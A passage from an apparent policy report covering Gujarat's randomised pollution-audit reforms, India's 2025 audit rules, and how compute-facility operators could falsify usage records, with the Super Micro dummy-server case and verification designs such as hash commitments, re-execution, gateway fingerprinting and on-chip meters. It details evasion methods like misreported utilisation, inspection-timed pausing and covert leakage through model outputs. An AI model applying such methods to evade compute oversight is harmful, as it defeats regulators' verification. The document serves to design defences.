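The experiment lasted two years. Over a longer period, plants might find ways to pay their assigned auditors secretly, or the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors they check. The results come from one state, mostly from textile plants, and from measurements that another team could repeat within days. Frequent random assignment would suit financial audits less well, since each new auditor has to learn the client's books, so the researchers suggest longer assignments for them.

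### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the audit scheme existed by court order, so they also needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that of these reforms, the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees. Its software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay the fixed cost. But they can't withhold the money from an auditor they dislike or offer more to a lenient one.

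The approved plan also included back-checks by academic experts, but the board had not begun them by 2019. Its officials read the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up the "practicable" suggestions first and left the rest for later. Officials gave no reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it.

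The board had too few staff. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India counted about 21,000 permits under the board's supervision in March 2008 and 73,500 in March 2020. Yet in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts, leaving 505. The board analysed only about a quarter more samples in 2019–20 than in 2007–08.

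The Comptroller, India's national auditor, also examined the environmental audits of 26 large units, such as power stations and refineries, for 2017–18 and 2018–19. The auditors' chimney readings did not match those in the board's own inspection reports or from continuous monitors, where plants had them. Only six of the 26 audits estimated total air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they could reflect different measurement days or poor work instead of falsification. A back-check could have resolved this sort of discrepancy.

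Random assignment itself continued. When the board postponed the 2020 audits in April of that year because of the pandemic, it still planned to assign auditors at random, according to Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020). No published study appears to have repeated the experiment's comparison with back-checks since. The state also never adopted accuracy pay, so it is unclear how much of the 80% fall in false compliance remains with two of the four parts missing.

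Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but struggled to adopt them. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) published a circular under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them from a fee charged to plants, with larger plants paying 25,000 rupees a year. In return, medium-risk plants would be exempt from routine inspections. The audits would therefore have replaced official checks, whereas Gujarat used both. 3ie reports that neither state had changed its system by 2019, and plants there still certified their own compliance once a year. Unlike Gujarat, the two states had no court order behind such audits and no existing group of auditors.

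### India's national rules of 2025

On 29 August 2025, India's environment ministry issued the Environment Audit Rules, which apply nationwide to projects that need environmental approvals. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) describes the audits as a supplement to government inspections. A designated agency will examine, certify and register the auditors and monitor their performance. Auditors may not check a company if they have a financial interest in it or prepared its environmental impact assessment.

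Rule 13 requires random assignment of auditors to projects. But rule 3 lists audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", the firm behind the project, among auditors' duties, and rule 12 also refers to tasks assigned by either the firm or the government. The ministry may intend random assignment only for official audits, with firms free to commission others, or it may intend firms to request an audit and accept whichever auditor they get. The first reading would preserve the old conflict of interest wherever a firm can rely on an audit it commissioned. Auditors' right to enter a site and collect samples covers only work assigned by government bodies.

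The rules don't settle who pays the auditors. Rule 14 leaves the size of the audit fee and how it is paid to government guidelines, which will bind the auditors. A fixed fee paid through a central pool would be close to the arrangement in the Gujarat experiment. If firms could negotiate the fee directly, they could reward lenient auditors even after random assignment, perhaps with later consulting work.

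The designated agency must monitor auditors, but no rule requires it to repeat a sample of their measurements or links their pay to accuracy. Auditors who falsify data can lose their registration permanently. Gujarat's old system had the same penalty, but it did little to deter auditors because nobody checked for false readings.

The rules took effect on publication, but before audits could begin, the ministry had to appoint the agency and issue guidelines on certification, registration and fees, and the agency had to certify enough auditors. By late 2026, there was little public evidence that audits were under way.

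Critics have focused on the rule that an official's report prevails when it conflicts with an auditor's, with written reasons and a senior civil servant's approval. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published in Law and Other Things, two law students argue that this rule makes the audits advisory and duplicates the work, without correcting the incentive to please a client. They suggest treating an audit as valid unless someone shows a serious error, and having regulators review a random subset.

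Their objection to the override seems too strong. In the Gujarat experiment, a second measurement also took precedence over the auditor's, and this kept auditors honest. The danger is that an official could overrule an accurate auditor without measuring anything, since rule 16 requires reasons but not a new sample. Random, unannounced re-measurements would address both concerns.

The audit reports also need not be public, although the register of auditors must be. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaign group, said that India has had environmental audits for over three decades, but that their findings rarely become public and often go unused. Without disclosure, he said, audits risk becoming "just another compliance formality".

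The Gujarat experiment cut pollution without publishing anything, but the regulator there was willing to shut off a plant's power. Publication matters more where the regulator is passive. In neighbouring Maharashtra, the regulator began publishing star ratings of large plants' emissions in 2017, and J-PAL reports, based on pilot results, that rated plants became more likely to receive a legal notice. Published audits would also let outsiders look for bunching and compare the readings with other records. The Comptroller could find the mismatches in Gujarat only because it had access to both the audits and the board's inspection reports.

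## How could the operator of a declared compute facility falsify its usage records?

The verifier of a declared compute facility would often have only the operator's records, with no second set of readings like the one India's national auditor used in Gujarat. There seems to be no public case yet of an operator falsifying its usage records, perhaps because few operators have had to submit any. The best guides to how an operator might do it are published proposals for compute reporting, the cheating found in other industries, and one criminal case about AI servers.

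### The records and who else holds a copy

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers compile billing records, logs of which customers had which accelerators and, where available, figures for utilisation or power draw. Providers would report each customer's total twice a year. A verifier would also want a list of the hardware and a description of the work.

| Record | What it shows | Who else may hold a copy |
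|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | Which accelerators are on site, by serial number | Sellers, carriers and customs have papers for each delivery |
| Allocation logs | Who had which accelerators, and when | Usually nobody, though a customer may keep its own log |
| Billing records | Accelerator-hours each customer paid for | The customer and its bank |
| Utilisation figures | How hard the accelerators worked | Usually nobody |
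| Electricity bills | Power used by the whole site | The electricity company, unless the site generates its own power |
| Descriptions of the work | What the accelerators were used for | The customer, who may want the same false description |

Delivery papers are the hardest of these records for an operator to rewrite. A US exporter must file a shipment's details electronically before it leaves, and the customs service and the Bureau of Industry and Security can read the filing. The carrier also has its own tracking data. But these papers show how many chips went to a customer over the years, not how many are in the building today. As Avellar and Grunewald note, the general US record-keeping rule doesn't require inventory logs. Only specially approved data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. Delivery records also become less complete as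 chips pass through small resellers abroad.

An AI company that runs its own data centre has no outside customers, so there are no invoices to compare with its usage records. The delivery papers and the electricity bill are the only records in the table that an outsider is likely to hold too. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and electricity use would collect figures on both.

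### How much a false figure changes the total

The formula that Avellar and Grunewald propose for a customer's compute shows how much a false figure matters:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations. Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that an accelerator reaches. Suppose a customer uses 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 50% utilisation for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). The total is

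2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The table shows how different false reports would change that total.

| What the operator reports | Accelerators | Utilisation | Days | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10,000 | 50% | 30 | 7.2 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Half the utilisation | 10,000 | 25% | 30 | 7.2 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten busy days as idle | 10,000 | 50% | 20 | 4.8 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
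| 2,000 accelerators left out | 8,000 | 50% | 30 | 5.8 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| All three | 8,000 | 25% | 20 | 3.8 million | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |

If the customer's limit were 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, the provider could hide the breach by reporting 25% utilisation. The false report would also pass the consistency check that Avellar and Grunewald propose, in which the provider compares its totals with the accelerator-hours it billed. The accelerator-hours would be the same as in the true report and would match the customer's invoices. The check is better at catching missing days or accelerators, but the provider runs it on its own records.

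Under the proposal by Avellar and Grunewald, a provider that can't measure utilisation may apply a default figure to its billed hours. The default determines whether the provider benefits from losing its data. With a default of 30%, a provider that lost its logs in this example would report 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 40% less than the true figure. With a default of 100%, it would report 5.2 × 10²⁵, twice the true figure, so it would have a good reason to preserve its logs. The American rules for chimney monitors work like the 100% default when a monitor is out of service for long enough.

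Two honest operators could also report different totals for the same work. Many accelerators can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the rules have to specify which peak to use. They also have to define "utilisation", because the figure on a data centre's dashboard is often the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, which can be near 100% while the chip runs far below its peak speed. If the rules leave these choices open, an operator can pick the lower figure without making up any data.

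The electricity bill offers a rough check on reported utilisation. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 0.5 kilowatts when idle and 1.5 at full speed, and that its power draw rises linearly with utilisation. Over 30 days, the 10,000 accelerators would use 7,200 megawatt-hours at 50% utilisation and 5,400 at 25%. An operator that ran them at 50% but reported 25% would have to explain an extra 1,800 megawatt-hours, a third more than its report implies. Hot weather or other tenants in the building might account for some of that. Power use is also an imperfect measure of computation, because a chip waiting for data still draws a fair amount.

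### False records and their precedents

An operator could report busy chips as idle, much as Southern Water reported no spills at Eastchurch, where nobody else was measuring the flow. As with the spills, this is easier than inventing a reading because the operator doesn't have to make up plausible details about what happened. An operator could also lower every figure a little, as some Chinese cities seem to have done with their air pollution readings before the monitors became automatic.

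An operator can instead report every chip-hour but label some of the work as something harmless. A limit on large training runs gives it a reason to report training as ordinary work for customers. Volkswagen's engine software documentation used a similar false label, describing the code that detected emissions tests as an acoustic condition. Lorry drivers who borrowed a colleague's tachograph card are an even closer precedent, because only the name on the record was false.

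An operator has more reason to mislabel chip-hours when the verifier looks for unexplained ones, as in the register that Scher and Thiergart describe. At 50% utilisation, a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations would take 3.6 million chip-hours, half the facility's total for a month. Leaving that many unexplained would be conspicuous, so the operator would have to report the chips as idle or attribute the hours to innocent-sounding work.

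The main near-term check on labels is to compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. For example, a biology laboratory that used an unusual amount of compute could look suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low in effectiveness because a determined buyer could set up or acquire a front company whose business would justify heavy use. A small mislabelled job would also barely change the totals, and they point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not take an exceptional amount of compute.

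A customer can also divide its work among several providers. If three providers each supplied a third of the 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, each would truthfully report about 0.9 × 10²⁵. Lorry drivers could split their hours in the same way by falsely reporting a card lost to get a second one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. That would help against a customer that uses its own name everywhere, but less against one that trades through several companies.

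An operator could leave chips or whole sites out of its records, a method comparable to the householder's second meter, Enron's hidden partnerships and Iraq's secret enrichment programme. Undeclared accelerators in a declared building would at least add to its electricity bill, but if they were at an undeclared site, every record from the declared site could be true.

Export controls create the opposite incentive. An operator that has illegally sold its chips wants to show that it still has them, so it overstates its inventory. Checking a sample of serial numbers against the list can expose this, but it can't find chips that were never on the list. A verifier would have to find those by starting from the delivery papers or searching for other sites.

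Southern Water's method was to behave well only on sampling days, and a compute facility could do the same during inspections. Developers routinely save the state of a long training run so that they can resume it after a fault. An operator with notice of a visit could therefore pause a forbidden run and lose little more than the time the inspectors spent on site. Software that recognised an audit and paused the run automatically would be a defeat device like Volkswagen's. If a forbidden run lasted ten days in a month, unannounced checks on three random days would have about a 72% chance of coinciding with it at least once, but checks with a day's notice might never do so.

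### The Super Micro servers

The best-documented example of someone allegedly deceiving inspectors about AI hardware concerns the location of the chips, not their use. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men associated with the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They are charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The indictment does not name Super Micro, and the company is not a defendant.

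According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. Prosecutors say the buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China without the required licence.

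The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often treat that total as the value of the smuggled goods, but prosecutors put a figure on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer to see whether it still had the servers. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, where the buyer was supposed to be storing its purchases. The US Commerce Department made its own check in December. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for it by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and that surveillance cameras recorded the work.

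The indictment describes a compliance auditor who was away enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer while Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Super Micro's compliance team had put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it was ordering.

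If these allegations are true, the scheme interfered with most of the measurement chain. The replicas replaced what inspectors came to sample, the stickers falsified the record, the order papers named a false user, and at least one auditor wasn't checking.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*). In October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, under an agreement with prosecutors. He admitted breaking export controls by diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China (聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*). In that report, the account of the staged servers and the lies to the Commerce Department official comes from prosecutors, not from Sun's admission. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. It is not public whether he has agreed to cooperate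 against the others (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

Liaw still denies the charges, and Sun's plea doesn't establish what Liaw knew. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported that the court moved Liaw's trial from 2 November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury, the panel that decides on criminal charges, had demanded documents from Super Micro. The lawyer argued that the documents could help the defence. Chang remains a fugitive, so no court has tested the allegations against either of the two men who worked for the company.

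Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its rules. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. The company dismissed some employees in connection with the investigation but published few details.

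Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an earlier internal review had also cleared the company. In 2024 a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion. By the prosecutors' dates, the smuggling was under way at the time. The 11 transactions may have been unrelated, but even a review of the transactions involved in the smuggling could have found consistent paperwork showing a real buyer, a stated use and proof of delivery, as a verifier in China's carbon market could have.

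Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

### Which checks would expose a replica

A serial-number check compares a sticker with a list, so a good copy of a server with the right sticker would pass. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering, and check company representatives' credentials against names submitted beforehand. They would prefer to use serial numbers only for screening, and then have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

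They rate on-site inspections as highly effective, meaning hard for any likely adversary to evade, although the only example they give in detail is the staged one. The ratings are their judgement, not test results. Inspections may well deserve a high rating if inspectors switch machines on, but not if they only read labels.

The proposal also has the company upload documents before an inspection, including a map of the racks and the names of the people who will guide the visitors. Inspectors need this information to know what to look for. But if the company has to send it shortly before each visit, it knows that inspectors are coming and has time to prepare. The men in the Super Micro case allegedly used such time to relabel replicas. If the company filed these documents regularly, inspectors could have them and still arrive without notice.

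Remote inspections are cheaper than on-site ones but easier to fake. An operator could replace a live camera feed with AI-generated video, so the auditor would give unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Each fixed camera would be in view of another, which would record anyone who interfered with it.

Another proposed option is for the Bureau of Industry and Security to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The burden on a data centre should be small, since it already replaces chips that fail. In one study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. If 500 of the 10,000 accelerators in the example had gone to another country, a request for 50 random chips would include at least one missing chip about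 92% of the time. The owner might send a replica or a relabelled chip, but trained embassy staff would have time to test it on a bench.

Inspectors are easy to deceive at a warehouse of boxed servers, because nobody expects the machines to be running. A working data centre would be harder to fake, since its servers draw power and answer commands. This makes the inventory easier to verify but helps less with the other records, because an operator with every declared chip in its rack could still misreport what the chips did.

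### Why chip-hours do not count AI instances

Even if the operator's total of 7.2 million chip-hours is exactly right, it isn't enough to work out how many AI instances were running. An instance is one running copy of a model, and the number of chips a copy needs varies enormously.

The 10,000 accelerators might spend the month training a single model. They might instead run 1,250 copies of a large model that needs eight chips per copy, or 10,000 copies of a small model that fits on one chip. If each large copy handled 40 conversations at once and each small copy handled 100, the facility would be running 50,000 conversations with the large model or a million with the small one. The chip-hours are the same in every case. The numbers are invented, but developers commonly split large models across chips and serve many users from one copy.

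The answer also depends on what someone wants to count. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must regulate AI reproduction, but they would have to decide whether a thousand conversations served by one copy of a model are one digital mind, a thousand, or none, which a meter can't settle. A saved copy that isn't running adds nothing to the chip-hours, though its owner could start it again at any time. One copy running twice as fast can also use as much compute as two at normal speed.

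A compute total can at best give an upper limit on how many AI systems a facility runs at once. The facility in the example averages 10¹⁹ operations per second, so if the smallest system of concern needs 10¹⁴ to run at normal speed, the limit is 100,000. If someone built an equally capable system that needed a tenth as much, the limit would rise to a million with no change in the chips or the records. To find the actual number, the verifier would need to know which models ran, how many chips each copy used and how many conversations each served, and those details would again come from the operator's own logs.

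## Can compute usage be metered so that falsification shows?

Almost every figure in an operator's usage record comes from logs that the operator can edit. The chips also have counters of their own. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre accelerator, counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power draw, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Engineers use these counters for debugging, and nobody designed them to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, conclude that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use. Whoever controls the server that houses the chip can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

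Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Proposals to fill this gap differ in whether they protect the record, the wires in and out of the building, or the measuring instrument.

### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

A cryptographic commitment fixes a record at a moment in time without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called its hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A compute facility could commit to its usage record as follows:

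1. Every hour, the operator writes a record for each chip, giving the job, the customer and the utilisation.
2. It adds a long random number to each record and hashes the result. Without the random number, the verifier could discover the utilisation by hashing every plausible figure and looking for a match.
3. It hashes the hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. It mixes in the previous hour's final hash, so that the hours form a chain.
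4. It sends the final hash to the verifier, who notes when it arrived.
5. Weeks later, the verifier names a chip and an hour. The operator hands over that record, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recompute the final one.

With 10,000 chips, the verifier needs only 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes, to check one record, and doesn't see the other 9,999 records. If the operator has altered the record since, the final hash won't match. Austria's cash registers protect old receipts in much the same way.

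*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) presents a working version for hardware benchmarks. It links 240 measurements by hash to the calculations based on them and the figures printed in the paper. Anyone can audit the whole archive offline, and a change to any byte makes the audit fail. The audit takes little computation because it makes a single pass and hashes each entry only once.

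The same system also tests whether a computation was right. Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), and checking such a product takes much less computation than repeating it. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, x, and compares A × (B × x) with C × x. If C is wrong, the two results match at most half the time, so checking with eight random columns misses a wrong answer at most 0.4% of the time. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, the eight checks together take about 1/85 as many multiplications as repeating the work. The check has to tolerate small rounding errors, but with the tolerance set for 16-bit arithmetic it flagged a product computed in 8-bit, so it could help expose an operator whose chips ran at a lower precision than it declared.

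Alpay and Başaran also attacked their own check, and a half-wrong result passed when the adversary knew the random columns in advance. The remedy was to derive the columns from the claimed answer, so nobody could know them before committing to an answer. Volkswagen and Southern Water also exploited tests whose details they knew beforehand.

A commitment can't ensure that the original record is true. An operator that records a busy chip as idle within the hour will have a valid hash of a false record. But it has to decide what to record before it knows which records the verifier will ask for, and it can't revise them when other evidence turns up. Alpay and Başaran accept that if someone has privileged control of the machine, the record also needs a "hardware root of trust", a component that this person can't alter.

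### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier can check whether a committed record was true in the first place by having some of the work repeated. This is called re-execution, and it is the computing equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat. The operator commits to the model, input, random numbers and output of each job. The verifier then picks jobs at random, and trusted machines run them again. If the operator invented a job or mislabelled it, the new output should differ from the committed one.

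Computations are easier to repeat than measurements of smoke, but the results can still differ slightly. Alpay and Başaran found that two cards of the same model gave bit-for-bit identical output on some programs, while other operations varied from run to run. The operator therefore has to record the chip type, the software version and which requests the chip processed together.

Suppose a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is

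1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The chance is nearly the same for a billion records as for a million. Detecting a smaller share of false records takes more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

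The formula counts records, however, and a forbidden training run might be a single long record. If it were the only false record among a million, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. The verifier should instead pick a chip and an hour at random and check the job that chip was running. In the earlier example, a facility with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and half of them go to a forbidden run that the operator has labelled as customer work. Seven random chip-hours would include part of that run more than 99% of the time. Even 300 would be only 0.004% of the month's chip-hours, although some jobs would need more re-running because they can't start in the middle.

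All of this assumes that the forbidden run is somewhere in the records. If the operator left it out, every remaining record could be true, and the verifier could re-run all of them and find nothing wrong. To catch omissions, the verifier needs a total that the operator didn't choose, such as all the data that crossed the facility's boundary or all the hours its chips were available.

### Fingerprinting all traffic

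Cankaya and colleagues propose to hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on the facility's connection to the outside world, and the chips would have no other link. It's designed mainly for facilities that serve a language model to customers:

1. A customer's request arrives, and the operator's equipment removes the internet encryption before passing it to the device.
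2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary identification numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
4. The verifier picks hashes at random. For each, the operator sends the matching requests and answers to a separate secure cluster.
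5. That cluster runs the model again and tests whether the result gives the same hash.

An operator could no longer hide a customer by leaving it out of its records, because the verifier would still have hashes of that customer's traffic and could ask what produced them.

Much of the design aims to avoid making both sides trust the same processor. Optical splitters, passive parts that copy the light in a fibre, let the operator see everything the device sends to the verifier and let both sides check the device's work. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two. But both sides still have to trust the cluster that repeats the work. The verifier must also be confident that the building has no hidden radio or extra cable, which requires physical surveillance that the proposal doesn't cover.

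Hashes protect the operator's secrets fairly well because they can't be reversed. A verifier could still guess the contents of a very short message by hashing likely phrases. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. Hashing at least ten tokens together would prevent this.

For a facility with 100,000 accelerators, a year's output would fill about 1,260 petabytes of storage. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the facility sends every token separately in 200 bytes of packaging, but it leaves out the cost of the secure cluster and the surveillance.

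Nobody has built the device, but its parts exist, and the German stock exchange already uses similar network taps to record when trades happen. A simulation of the packet-cleaning software handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at full speed with specialised network switches, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than security testing.

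The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Re-execution has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring re-execution to match the answers exactly would largely stop this leak, and some developers have shown that their systems can produce identical answers each time.

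The device also can't detect work whose results stay inside the building. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep it there. If the operator then used that model to answer customers, re-execution could expose it, because the answers would not match the declared model's. But if only the operator's own staff used the model on site, there might be no traffic to check.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure: dividing a facility into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could still carry text answers, but they would keep the groups from training a large model together efficiently. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, although inspectors would have to check the cabling.

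### Accounting for every chip-hour

The alternative total is capacity, which is 720 hours per accelerator in a 30-day month. The operator has to account for each hour as declared work or idle time. The register that Scher and Thiergart describe relies on this total.

Whether a forbidden run could fit in the chip-hours that the verifier has not confirmed depends on how fast the hidden work could go. In the example, a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations takes 3.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation. If the verifier has confirmed 5 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, the remaining 2.2 million appear to be too few. But at 90% utilisation, the same run takes 2 million and would fit. To rule it out even at 100% utilisation, the verifier would have to leave fewer than 1.8 million chip-hours unconfirmed.

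An operator might also exaggerate how long its honest work took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best utilisation a given job could reach on given hardware as an open research problem. Without such an estimate, a verifier could confirm that the job ran but not that it needed all the hours claimed.

A method suggested by Monfared and colleagues could help check hours declared as idle. It tests chips by sending them puzzles at unpredictable times. In one version, the challenger sends random numbers, which the chip must use to generate large matrices and multiply them. A chip busy with something else takes longer to reply. The challenger can check the answer with little computation and compare the average reply time over many rounds with a limit. The test doesn't depend on the chip's counters or on secret keys, and tight deadlines make it hard to pass the puzzle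 to a distant machine. But the puzzles take up computing time and electricity, and Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use, not proof.

Power meters can also help to check reported idle time, since they can sit outside the chip and beyond the operator's control. On their own, they set only a loose limit on hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates from tests on an Nvidia A100 that even a perfect reading can't exclude hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip does more operations per second at lower precision. This is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but the paper also constructs a schedule that hides at least 0.41 times capacity.

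The limit is much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. In the most restricted case, the hidden work falls to 5.9% of capacity. If the same share held across the 10,000 accelerators in the example, hidden work could still reach 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a little over four months. A limit on total compute would therefore have to allow for undetected work over the whole project, not month by month.

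### A meter in or beside the chip

A trustworthy meter on every accelerator would make much of this inference unnecessary. The cheapest way to provide one is to adapt the counters chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined operator, because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware, but thinks it may be adequate where cloud providers cooperate.

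A more ambitious design scatters small security circuits across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks essential functions unless the chip receives a new licence. A circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Someone trying to disable the system would have to defeat many circuits, but the circuits are exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single casing around them.

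*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which encloses each accelerator and its memory in a secure case with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which would count the work and sign the result with a secret key. Guarantee processors on different chips could also combine their counts, which matters because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators.

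If someone attacks the tamper-responding case, a separate circuit erases the secret key, and the owners can choose to have the circuit destroy the accelerator too. A chip without its key can no longer sign anything, so missing reports are also evidence of the attack. To protect the operator's secrets, the processors can certify that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of compute without disclosing the exact amount or how the model works.

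FlexHEG shifts much of the trust to manufacturing, because all parties need confidence that the processor and case match the published design and that nobody added a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain secure and monitored. They also suggest that the processor should block the accelerator unless it receives a software update every few months. The updates would keep the processor secure, but whoever controls them could also stop the chip. That could be the owner or a group of states that must agree, and the choice might matter more to buyers than the cost of the extra hardware.

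The main evidence for on-chip meters is still theoretical. Ansari classes them as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor would slow the chip. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in November 2024, when they thought one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

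Existing accelerators offer a limited form of attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity or state. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments these statements rely on, and according to Monfared and colleagues, Nvidia's version is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. That limitation may be acceptable when a cloud customer wants protection from a dishonest employee, but it is serious when the operator itself has the chips for years and wants to falsify the statement.

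Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident meters, not impossible-to-defeat ones. This seems right for an operator that has a reputation or a licence to lose. It works less well if the only trace of tampering is inside the case, because someone would have to open and examine a sample of chips, and inspectors of ordinary seals miss a lot of tampering.

### Bills that the customer can check

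Cloud customers also want trustworthy meters, because they pay by the token and can't see how many the provider used. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called TokenProv. It covers requests that pass from a customer's software to a broker, which chooses a provider to run the model. Both sides of each handover sign a record of it. After the bill arrives, an auditor checks that every call a provider accepted matches exactly one receipt, and adds up the charges again. The check fails if a call appears on the bill twice or not at all.

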